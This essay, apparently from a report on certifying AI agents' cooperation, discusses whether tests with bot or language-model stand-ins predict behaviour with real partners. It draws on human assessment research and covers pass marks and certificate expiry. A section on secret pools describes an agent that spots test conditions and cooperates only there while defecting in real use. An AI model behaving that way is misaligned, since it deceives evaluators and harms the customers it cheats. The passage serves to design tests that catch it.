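Most cooperation tests use scripted bots, trained policies or other language models as stand-ins for the people and systems an agent will meet in deployment. Claim 4, that the agent will cooperate in deployment, therefore depends on whether results with stand-ins predict results with real partners. People who test human teamwork and conversation faced this problem long before AI developers did, and they have collected some of the evidence that AI testers still need.

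### Computer-controlled classmates

In 2015, PISA, an international survey of what 15-year-olds can do, added a test of collaborative problem solving in which each student worked with computer agents instead of other people. About 125,000 students in 52 countries and economies took it, according to ACER, an Australian educational research organisation. *Complex Problem Solving in Assessments of Collaborative Problem Solving* describes how the test combined three collaboration processes, such as establishing a shared understanding, with four problem-solving processes to give 12 skills to assess.

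PISA has to compare countries, and a student paired with a brilliant classmate doesn't take the same test as one paired with a lazy classmate. Using agents as partners solved this problem. Critics regard working with such agents as a poor substitute for natural collaboration. Students communicated with them by choosing from preset messages, so they had to recognise a good reply but never had to compose one. They also never had to deal with a teammate whose misunderstanding the designers hadn't foreseen.

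*The assessment of collaborative problem solving in PISA 2015* (Herborn et al., 2020) reports a study that replaced the agents with real students. The 386 participants did the original tasks and knew whether their partners were human. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of partner, but they took more actions when working with people.

This is limited support for stand-ins, because the human partners also had to pick from preset replies and so shared many of the agents' constraints. Equal averages also don't show that each student scored about the same with both kinds of partner. If half the students score 10 points higher with people than with agents and the other half score 10 points lower, the averages are equal, but the students may rank differently with each kind of partner. A certificate describes one agent, so its issuer needs to know how closely each test-taker's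 score with stand-ins corresponds to its score with real partners.

### Whose performance a speaking exam measures

In some language exams, two candidates talk to each other while examiners listen. The format produces more natural conversation than an interview, but it makes each candidate part of the other's test. McNamara (1997), in *‘Interaction’ in second language performance assessment*, asked whose performance such a test captures and argued that performance is intrinsically social.

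Young's *Interactional Competence in Language Learning, Teaching, and Testing* retells an example from an earlier ethnography that makes the strongest case for treating performance as a property of the pair. A Navajo father comes to collect his son from kindergarten and stands silently in the doorway, looking at the floor. The Anglo-American teacher says good morning, gives her name and waits for his. In his community silence is a polite answer, and saying his own name would break a taboo, but she is likely to think him rude. A Navajo teacher might have seen nothing wrong with the same behaviour. More tests of the father alone can't settle whether he is "good at greetings", because he can already do everything a greeting in his own community requires. The difficulty arises because the two adults don't share an understanding of what a greeting is. Young concludes that competence in interaction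 is "what a person does together with others".

Chalhoub-Deville (2003), in *Second language interaction*, adds that ability and context change each other, which makes it hard to treat a partner as noise to be averaged away. Young describes a Vietnamese student who met an American tutor once a week to revise his essays. At first he said little except "yeah". His short replies encouraged her to keep talking, and her long turns left him little to do but agree. Four weeks later he was identifying the problems and suggesting revisions himself. He had probably learned something, but a tester who scored him on the first meeting would have blamed him alone for a pattern that both of them produced.

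Some testers respond by defining the ability as something one person can have. May, Nakatsuhara and colleagues, in *Developing tools for learning oriented assessment of interactional competence*, treat it as the ability to build a conversation with someone else. Examiners in Cambridge's B2 First exam score each member of a pair separately. Roever and Kasper (2018), in *Speaking in turns and sequences*, also accept that both speakers create the conversation, but argue that raters can judge how well each speaker uses conversational tools, such as leading up to a request.

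Defining the ability doesn't show that it carries over to another partner. Chalhoub-Deville's own position leaves that question open to evidence, since she allows that some contexts bring out stable features of ability while others produce variable performance. If performance were entirely a property of the pair, a candidate's score with one partner wouldn't help predict their score with the next.

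In 2009 Larry Davis tested 20 Chinese learners of English, once with a partner of similar proficiency and once with a partner of different proficiency. The partner's level had no effect on average scores, but individual scores changed by between −50 and +21 percent. *Interaction in a paired oral assessment* (Son, 2016) reports those figures and repeats the experiment with 24 Korean students. The weaker 12 averaged 14.9 out of 25 with a weak partner and 15.2 with a strong one, while the stronger 12 averaged 22.5 with either. Individual scores changed by between −35 and +11 percent.

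Son also found a correlation of 0.94 between the scores from the two pairings, but much of it comes from the gap between two very different groups, because Son had left out candidates of intermediate ability. Based on the published averages and spreads, this gap would have produced an overall correlation of about 0.74 even if changing partners had completely scrambled the order within each group. A rough correction for the gap gives a correlation of about 0.77 within the groups. An AI test that mixes small, outdated models with the best current ones would make its stand-ins look better in the same way.

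Examiners in speaking exams can also make allowances for a partner who dominates the conversation. The weaker candidates in Son's study said less when their partner was strong, averaging 157 words compared with 183, but they lost no marks for it. Payoffs include no such adjustment, so cooperation scores may well depend more on the partner than these marks do.

Examiners' marks also vary with whether they score one speaker or the pair. In *Exploring shared and individual assessment of paired oral interactions*, Uludag, McDonough and Trofimovich (2022) had 60 raters mark six recorded conversations, some scoring one speaker and others the pair. Individuals got higher marks than pairs for managing the conversation. An earlier study by two of the same researchers found the opposite, so the direction of the effect remains uncertain.

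### What one person adds to many teams

Two partners per candidate are too few to separate a person's contribution from a lucky pairing. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) used more teams and randomly assigned people to them.

1. Each person works alone on three kinds of task: memorising material, finding the maximum of an unknown function, and spotting patterns in shapes.
2. The researchers randomly form teams of three, subject to a balance of skill levels, and give them group versions of the same tasks. Each person joins up to four teams.
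3. They predict each team's result from its members' individual scores, then subtract the prediction from the actual result.
4. They average these differences over all the teams a person joined, which gives that person's "team player index".

Suppose three of a person's teams beat their predictions by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and a fourth falls short by 0.2. The person's index is the average, 0.15. With only one team, nobody could tell which member was responsible for the result. But if a person's teams repeatedly beat their predictions, that is evidence about that person, because the teammates were chosen at random. The social relations model separates individual effects from relationship effects for a similar reason.

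The study covered 255 people and 343 teams. Someone one standard deviation above average as a team player raised a team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 percent of the effect of individual skill at the task. The index correlated weakly with a test of reading emotions from people's eyes (0.16) and hardly at all with IQ.

So people do carry something from one team to another, which the strict view that performance belongs to the group can't explain. But one member's contribution as a team player accounts for less than 2 percent of the variance in a team's score on a task (the square of the unrounded figure, 0.129). Weidmann and Deming also warn that an index based on four teams is noisy for any one person. Teams with better team players did somewhat better on a fourth task that they hadn't used to build the index, but with 85 teams the difference could easily have been luck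 ($p=0.185$).

This design is much easier to run at scale with an AI agent, because a tester can put copies of the agent into hundreds of randomly formed teams. With that many teams, the agent's score may be reliable enough to certify, even though one person's score is too noisy. The teammates still have to resemble those the agent will meet later.

### Leading people and leading GPT-4o

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of real partners with AI stand-ins. In the study, 249 people each led six teams of human followers and six teams of followers played by GPT-4o. About half of them led the human teams first.

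In each puzzle, such as diagnosing a faulty machine, a leader and three followers each received some clues that nobody else had. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to draw out the clues and assign probabilities to five possible answers. The human and AI versions used different puzzles of equivalent structure and difficulty. Results depended heavily on the leader in both versions. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 percent of the puzzles, compared with 10 percent for those one standard deviation below.

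Leaders' average scores with the two kinds of follower had a correlation of 0.67. Noise in both sets of scores lowers that figure, so the researchers also estimated what it would be without the noise:

$$\rho=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_H}}$$

Here $r$ is the observed correlation, and $\rho_A$ and $\rho_H$ are the reliabilities of the scores with AI and human followers. The corrected correlation was 0.81, with a 95 percent interval from 0.72 to 0.88. The observed and corrected correlations imply a typical reliability of about 0.83.

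Some of this agreement reflects skills that would help a leader with any kind of follower. After the researchers controlled for leaders' typing speed, fluid intelligence and skill at solving the puzzles alone, the correlation fell to 0.52, or 0.69 when corrected. This lower correlation is still substantial, and it is the better estimate of how well the AI version captures leadership itself.

The two versions differed in some ways. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with people, but not with GPT-4o. Skill at recognising emotions correlated at 0.45 with success in the human version and at 0.37 in the AI version, though this difference could be due to chance. Some leaders said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and sometimes suggested ways to approach the puzzle. The AI version cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version,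 so a tester might accept its shortcomings for a first screening.

The 0.81 applies to swapping human and AI followers on the same kind of puzzle, in the same laboratory, a day or two apart. Weidmann and colleagues say the crucial next step is to link the results to leadership in real settings. The figure therefore supports one part of claim 4, that AI followers can replace human ones, but doesn't show that good leaders in the puzzles are good leaders at work.

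### From one game to another

Changing the task may matter as much as changing the partner. In economic games, where players divide money or contribute to a common fund, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that people who paid to benefit others in one game tended to do so in other games and at later dates. They called this a "cooperative phenotype". McAuliffe and colleagues took up the harder question in 2018, in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*

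Even strong agreement between games can't answer that question, because in all of them strangers follow stated rules and make explicit choices about money. Someone may behave consistently across the games because they are generally willing to help, or because they have a consistent idea of what such games are for. The second explanation is a particular worry with language models. The models in the collective-risk game gave far less once the instructions stated that only their own cash mattered, so several games with the same vague instructions could all produce the same misleading result.

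### Human proxies for AI agents

Testing AI agents with people is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. A cheaper option is to train programs to play as people do. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built such "human proxies" from a large collection of human games of Hanabi. The organisers deliberately limit developers to 3,079 of these games for training. They also host the proxies themselves and don't release them, so developers can't train agents against their own copies.

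A good proxy must play like a human, but that may not be enough. Records of people playing together show how people respond to human moves, but much less about how they respond to an AI agent's unfamiliar hints. A person might become confused by those hints, ask for a different approach after the game, or learn the agent's habits. A proxy could predict most human moves correctly and still react differently from a person at the moments that separate a good AI partner from a bad one. To check this directly, researchers can have the same agents play with both proxies and people, then compare the scores.

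Human partners also differ from one another. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which two AI agents and a group of human experts, defined as players with more than 500 hours of experience, played Hanabi with a range of unfamiliar partners. The researchers gave everyone random usernames and made the agents pause before moving, so that their speed wouldn't reveal them. Both agents outscored the experts overall, but the experts had a clear lead when their partners were other experts.

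Each group played few games, so the size of that reversal is uncertain. But it shows how even a proxy that imitated its source perfectly could mislead a buyer. The AI agents might score higher than the humans with a proxy based on casual players, and lower with one based on experts.

When the real partners will be other AI agents, testers can compare an agent's scores with designed bots to its scores with other developers' agents. The Concordia Contest did this in its final round. The rank correlation between the six finalists' Elo orders with the organisers' bots and with one another was −0.14. Six agents are too few to show that the bots had no predictive value, especially since five of them reached the final because they had similarly high ratings.

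### How high the correlation has to be

No single correlation makes claim 4 true, but we can work out what a given correlation means for a buyer. Suppose a tester scores many agents with stand-ins and then measures how well each does with real partners. If both sets of results follow bell curves, the correlation between them determines how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen agents does better in deployment. It also determines the margin of error for one agent, given here in standard deviations of the deployment results.

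| Correlation | Variance in deployment results explained | Higher scorer is better in deployment | 95 percent margin for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | ±1.70 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% | ±1.40 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% | ±1.18 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% | ±0.85 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 90% | ±0.61 |

Without any test, the margin would be ±1.96. A correlation of 0.7 reduces it by less than a third, which may be enough to draw up a shortlist but is weak support for a promise about a single agent. A correlation of about 0.9 seems a reasonable minimum for a certificate, though this is a judgement, not an established standard. A buyer who could lose a lot from one bad negotiation might want a higher correlation.

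The tester shouldn't correct this correlation for noise in the stand-in test, because the buyer has to rely on the noisy score. Correcting for noise in the deployment results is reasonable, because the buyer cares about long-run performance. If both leadership scores had a reliability of 0.83, correcting only for noise in the human results would give a correlation of about 0.74. By the standard suggested here, even this unusually successful test would not support certifying an individual.

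A correlation estimated from few agents is also imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.9 among eight agents has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. Raising the lower end to 0.8 would take about 31 reasonably independent agents.

The correlation can be high even if every agent earns 20 percent less with people than with bots. So the tester also has to compare the earnings themselves, and report separate results for any group of partners with whom an agent does much worse. Otherwise, an average over all customers could hide that an agent cheats inexperienced ones.

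### Why results from people may not carry over

Weidmann and colleagues tested leaders who varied widely. Developers might submit only agents that had already done well in similar tests, and a narrower range lowers the correlation even if the relationship between the two scores stays the same. If the spread of true scores with stand-ins is $u$ times as wide as before, and the scatter around the relationship doesn't change, the new correlation is

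$$r_u=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With half the original spread, a correlation of 0.81 falls to 0.57.

The leadership puzzles also gave everyone the same goal, so followers had no reason to hide a clue or demand something in return. The study therefore can't show whether AI stand-ins predict how people behave when interests conflict. An agent that learns to exploit a language model's politeness may do well with stand-ins but badly with a suspicious customer.

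The change also differs in direction, because human leaders moved between AI followers and human ones, while an AI agent tested with other language models may go from partners much like itself to quite different ones in deployment. Performance can drop sharply when success depends on shared habits, as it did for the Hanabi agents that excelled in self-play and failed with unfamiliar partners. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text or be versions of the same model, so a tester could mistake their similarity for a general ability to cooperate.

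The human leaders in the experiment could not practise against the GPT-4o followers for millions of rounds, but an AI developer can train an agent that way against any stand-in it can obtain or copy closely. Such training may raise the agent's scores with the stand-ins without improving its results with people, in which case a correlation measured beforehand would no longer apply. Keeping the stand-ins on a private system makes this harder, but developers can still learn something about them from repeated submissions. A tester can detect the problem by testing some of the newly trained agents with real partners and checking whether both scores have risen together.

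## Setting a pass mark and deciding when a certificate expires

A certificate is meant to assure a buyer that an agent is good enough, so the agent's score has to be compared with a fixed pass mark. Reliable rankings aren't enough to show that an agent meets that standard. The best of ten agents may still be a poor negotiator, and generous co-players can raise every agent's score without changing the ranking.

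### Errors that a ranking hides

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Educational Measurement*, distinguish relative from absolute error. Relative error misplaces an agent in comparison with the others. Absolute error is the gap between an agent's observed average and its universe score. In the notation used earlier for agents, co-players and games, the variance of the absolute error and the matching "dependability coefficient" $\Phi$ are

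$$\sigma_\Delta^2=\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{ac}^2}{n_c}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_c\,n_g},\qquad \Phi=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_\Delta^2}.$$

A pass mark adds an error term, $\sigma_c^2$, which is the variance in how generous co-players are to all agents. Generous co-players raise every agent's score, which leaves the ranking unchanged but can put every agent over the pass mark. If the certificate covers only a named pool of co-players, only luck counts as error.

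This example uses the invented variances from the reliability section (0.010 for agents, 0.020 for co-players, 0.030 for their interaction and 0.100 for luck in a single game) and a total of 400 games. The agent scores 0.75, and the pass mark is 0.65.

| Claim | Standard error | Lower 95% bound | Score needed for the bound to clear 0.65 | Dependability | Same result on two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
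| Named pool of 4 | 0.016 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.986 | 95% |
| New co-players, 4 tested | 0.113 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.440 | 64% |
| New co-players, 16 tested | 0.058 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.748 | 77% |
| New co-players, 40 tested | 0.039 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.870 | 84% |

The same 0.75 therefore passes easily for claim 1 but passes for claim 2 only if the tester uses at least 22 co-players. These bounds are generous because they assume that the tester knows the variances from a larger study. A tester who has only this agent's averages against four co-players would have to multiply the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96, which lowers the bound from 0.53 to about 0.39.

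Hardy and colleagues calculated dependability for models on their nine leaderboard benchmarks. It stayed near zero on several benchmarks even as extra tasks improved the rankings, and they concluded that none of the nine could support reliable absolute scores. The calculation used a simpler statistical model than their main analysis, and they call it illustrative, but it gives reason to doubt that existing agent tests can support pass marks.

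### Wrong passes and wrong failures

An agent far above the pass mark passes even if its score is imprecise. AERA, APA and NCME therefore ask testers to report the standard error near the mark and the percentage of test-takers who would get the same result if tested twice, which would be 50 percent if a coin toss decided each result. The last column of the table estimates this percentage for a hard case, in which agents' universe scores follow a bell curve centred on the mark.

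False passes and false failures harm different people. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) point out in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* that a false pass exposes the public to an unqualified practitioner, a false failure shrinks the supply of qualified ones, and a testing programme can't tell which borderline candidates it has misjudged. Requiring the lower bound to clear the pass mark protects buyers but harms developers, whose qualified agents fail more often. An agent with a universe score of exactly 0.75 would pass under that rule only 14 percent of the time with four new co-players, and 73 percent with 40.

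Retakes also produce false passes. Suppose an agent's universe score is 0.60, and the tester passes any agent that scores 0.65 or more with four randomly drawn co-players. The agent passes one attempt in three. If the developer can try three times with three fresh pools and keep the best result, the chance of passing rises to 70 percent. Averaging the three attempts lowers it to 22 percent. Margolis and colleagues list averaging among the rules that licensing bodies have considered, and warn that a higher mark for repeat candidates raises questions of equal treatment. For AI agents, any limit on attempts has to cover near-copies as well, since a developer can easily resubmit an agent under a new name.

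### Where the mark comes from

*Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) recounts that in 1978 Gene Glass called the setting of pass marks "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". His opponents mostly replied that a judgement need not be capricious, but nobody has since found a way to set a pass mark without judgement. According to *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (2017), different methods tend to give different marks, and there is no true mark by which to choose between them.

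Licensing bodies most often use versions of the Angoff method. Panellists picture a candidate who is only just acceptable and estimate its chance of success on each question. For a negotiating agent, they could do this for each kind of co-player. Say they expect a barely acceptable agent to reach a fair deal with 80 percent of easygoing buyers, 60 percent of hard bargainers and 35 percent of bluffers. If those kinds make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the universe, the mark is

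$$0.5\times0.80+0.3\times0.60+0.2\times0.35=0.65.$$

Swapping the shares of easygoing buyers and bluffers lowers the pass mark from 0.65 to about 0.52. The mark, like the score, depends on the universe of co-players, so a tester who still uses 0.65 in this tougher market will fail agents that the panel considers acceptable.

The pass mark also depends on who sits on the panel. Margolis and colleagues note that experienced professionals may want a high mark because it keeps competitors out, while educators may want a low one because it makes their courses look good. With negotiating agents, the people the agent negotiates with also have an interest in where the mark is set. A panel drawn only from companies that want to buy such agents might set a demanding mark for the agent's own earnings and none for how it treats anybody else.

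Before adopting a pass mark, the tester should check what trivial agents score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks in one evaluation. In the three-strategy prisoner's dilemma with equal weights, Always Defect scores 2.47 and Tit for Tat 2.30, so no pass mark can admit Tit for Tat and exclude Always Defect. The tester can separate them by adding a second requirement, for example that co-players earn at least 1.5 points per round on average. Co-players earn 2.47 with Tit for Tat and 0.63 with Always Defect.

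Agents' performance in use can later show whether the pass mark separates good agents from bad ones. Margolis and colleagues report that board-certified specialists in internal medicine were five times less likely to face disciplinary action than uncertified ones, though certified doctors may differ in other ways, so the examination may not explain the whole difference. The comparison was possible because doctors can practise that specialty without the certificate. Where a licence is compulsory, people who fail can't practise, so their work can't be compared with that of people who pass. The same problem would arise if buyers used only certified agents, but a tester could reduce it by letting a few failed agents handle low-value deals.

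### When the other players change

A certificate can go out of date without any change in the agent if the mix of co-players changes. Suppose the universe of co-players is 10 percent Always Cooperate, 10 percent Always Defect and 80 percent Tit for Tat. Always Defect scores 1.72, Always Cooperate 2.70 and Tit for Tat 2.79. If the shares of Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat are swapped, Always Defect scores 4.24 and the other two scores stay the same. With a pass mark of 2.5, Always Defect fails under the first mix but gets the highest score under the second.

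If $s$ is the share of Always Cooperate and $d$ the share of Always Defect, the three scores are

$$\text{Always Cooperate}=3-3d,\qquad \text{Tit for Tat}=3-2.1d,\qquad \text{Always Defect}=1.4+3.6s-0.4d.$$

These formulas let a certificate expire when the mix of co-players crosses a threshold, which is more informative than an expiry date. Tit for Tat stays above the pass mark of 2.5 until defectors exceed about 24 percent of co-players, and Always Cooperate does so until they exceed about 17 percent. When defectors make up 10 percent of co-players, Always Defect starts to pass once unconditional cooperators reach 32 percent.

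Certification can itself change these shares. In the first population, Always Cooperate passes with 2.70, only 0.09 behind Tit for Tat, so buyers who find it simpler to run have little reason to reject it. If enough of them switch, the market drifts towards the second population, where defection scores 4.24 and attracts imitators. Once defectors exceed 17 percent, Always Cooperate no longer qualifies for its certificate, even though the certificate was correct when issued.

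### When to test again

Any change to the agent's model, instructions or surrounding software, even one that looks cosmetic, is a reason to retest. In the self-play experiments described earlier, rewording a character description sharply changed GPT-5.2's cooperation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change which moved one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points moved another's by only 1, so a tester can't tell from the wording which edits are safe.

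A full retest after every edit would take a lot of work, but a check against the old pool would take less. With the invented variances, about 630 games with each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.05 in the average score. The tester should also compare the versions co-player by co-player, because the average can hide losses with some co-players if the agent gains with others.

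New co-players require a different check. Scores vary so much between pairings that one bad result is weak evidence of a change. An agent certified at 0.75 could score 0.35 with a single newcomer even if nothing had changed. The tester can learn more by having the agent play 100 games with each of ten newcomers. If its average over all ten falls below about 0.59, the original estimate from 40 co-players is probably out of date. Replacing the software that plays the customers also counts as a change of co-players. Caban cites tests in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points with the choice of simulated user, which is most of the gap between 0.75 and the pass mark.

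Adaptation is harder to catch, since an agent with a memory may change without an update, and its regular partners may learn to exploit it. Some medical boards now send doctors between one and about 30 questions every month or two instead of relying on one large examination. An agent could similarly be tested in a few games a month with freshly drawn co-players. A fixed expiry date is still useful as a backstop, and a certificate that lasts for years is hard to justify while new models arrive every few months.

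### Known pools and secret pools

Developers who know the pool can build an agent for it. For example, an agent built for the three-strategy pool could defect in the first round. If the co-player also defects, it must be Always Defect, and the agent keeps defecting. Otherwise, the agent cooperates in the second round and watches how the co-player responds to the first defection. Always Cooperate still cooperates, so the agent defects for the remaining eight rounds. Tit for Tat retaliates once, and the agent then cooperates until round ten, when it defects.

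This agent's average of 2.97 points per round, well ahead of Always Defect and Tit for Tat, supports claim 1 but is almost no evidence for claim 2. When the agent plays a bot that retaliates permanently after one defection, it mistakes the bot for Tit for Tat, cooperates in vain for seven more rounds, and ends with 0.6 points per round. Tit for Tat gets 3 from the same bot.

Human testing programmes have the same problem with leaked questions. Margolis and colleagues describe continuous, at-home certification programmes that reveal the answers straight away and therefore need newly written questions every year. Software can generate thousands of questions from a template, but few if any studies show that seeing one doesn't help with the next. The same doubt applies to generated bots, since playing with one may help an agent play with the next.

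Secrecy conflicts with the disclosure that claim 1 requires. A workable compromise is to publish the kinds of co-player and their weights, lodge the exact bots with an independent auditor before testing begins, and release them once they are no longer in use. Rotation also makes some editions easier than others. With 16 co-players in each edition, the average difficulty of two randomly drawn pools typically differs by about 0.05. The tester can correct for this difference by running a few unchanged reference agents through both editions, but cannot correct in this way for a new co-player that happens to suit one particular agent.

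A secret pool doesn't help if the agent can tell that it is in a test. Language models sometimes can, and simulated partners may give them clues. Caban reports that simulated users ask more questions than real ones, are more polite and take turns unnaturally. An agent could play Tit for Tat whenever it notices such signs and Always Defect otherwise. Its test results would be identical to Tit for Tat's, with the same reliability and model fit, so no analysis of the test data alone could expose it. The tester has to compare test games with records from real use, or slip test partners into ordinary traffic with the operator's consent. The tester can also check whether a separate classifier can tell test transcripts from real ones. If it can, the agent may be able to as well.

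### What current schemes certify

AIUC-1 is a commercial standard for AI agents that already leads to a certificate. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes it as the initiative of a single small company and lists six principles: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. None of the six is a score for results with other agents. The "reliability" principle refers to predictable behaviour and proper handling of errors, not psychometric reliability. "Society" comes closest to cooperation, since it covers whether an agent's behaviour fits social norms, ethics and regulation.

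*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, describes a scheme that combines adversarial testing with a structured audit, in which BSI examines an organisation's governance, policies and controls. A company could have excellent controls and still run an agent that haggles badly or cheats inexperienced customers.

In the United States, NIST announced three pillars for its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*: voluntary guidelines and standards led by industry, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The initiative's goal is for agents to "interoperate smoothly", but a shared protocol ensures only that two agents can exchange offers, not that the offers are fair. Neither AIUC-1's principles nor NIST's pillars specify a pool of co-players or a pass mark for cooperation, so neither gives a buyer evidence about how well an agent cooperates.

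### What a certificate should contain

A cooperation certificate would need to give more detail than a badge. The table shows an example certificate for the invented agent, using a universe of price negotiations in which 70 percent of buyers are human.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, instructions, surrounding software and memory settings |
| Claim | Claim 2: new co-players of the same kind |
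| Universe | One-to-one price negotiations in English; 70% human buyers, 30% software agents released in the past year |
| Pool and weights | 28 people and 12 software agents, drawn separately and weighted equally; 10 games with each; software versions lodged with an auditor |
| Scoring | The rule for turning a deal into a score from 0 to 1, and who or what applies it |
| Score and error | 0.75, standard error 0.039, 95% interval 0.67 to 0.83 |
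| Pass mark | 0.65, set by a named panel; scores of trivial agents attached |
| Effect on co-players | Their average earnings, with a minimum |
| Worst pairings | Buyers who bluff about deadlines: 0.41 in 100 fresh games |
| Attempts | Second submission; result of the first attached |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the agent changes, the share of software buyers passes a stated limit, or monthly checks fall below 0.59 |

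If a language model does the scoring, the certificate should also include a measure of how well the model agrees with other raters. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for any scoring that decides whether an agent may be deployed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The worst pairings need fresh games because the lowest of 40 results is partly bad luck. With ten games per co-player, the lowest result would typically be about 0.22 below average even if the agent did equally well with every co-player. Retesting the bottom few removes most of this effect and shows which partners a buyer should worry about.

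A certificate's title should be as narrow as the test. Margolis and colleagues discuss cancer specialists who take an examination focused on breast cancer and receive a certificate in general oncology, which patients may misread. "Certified cooperative" would mislead buyers in the same way. A title such as "Passed for one-to-one price negotiation in English" would let a buyer check whether the certificate covers the job.
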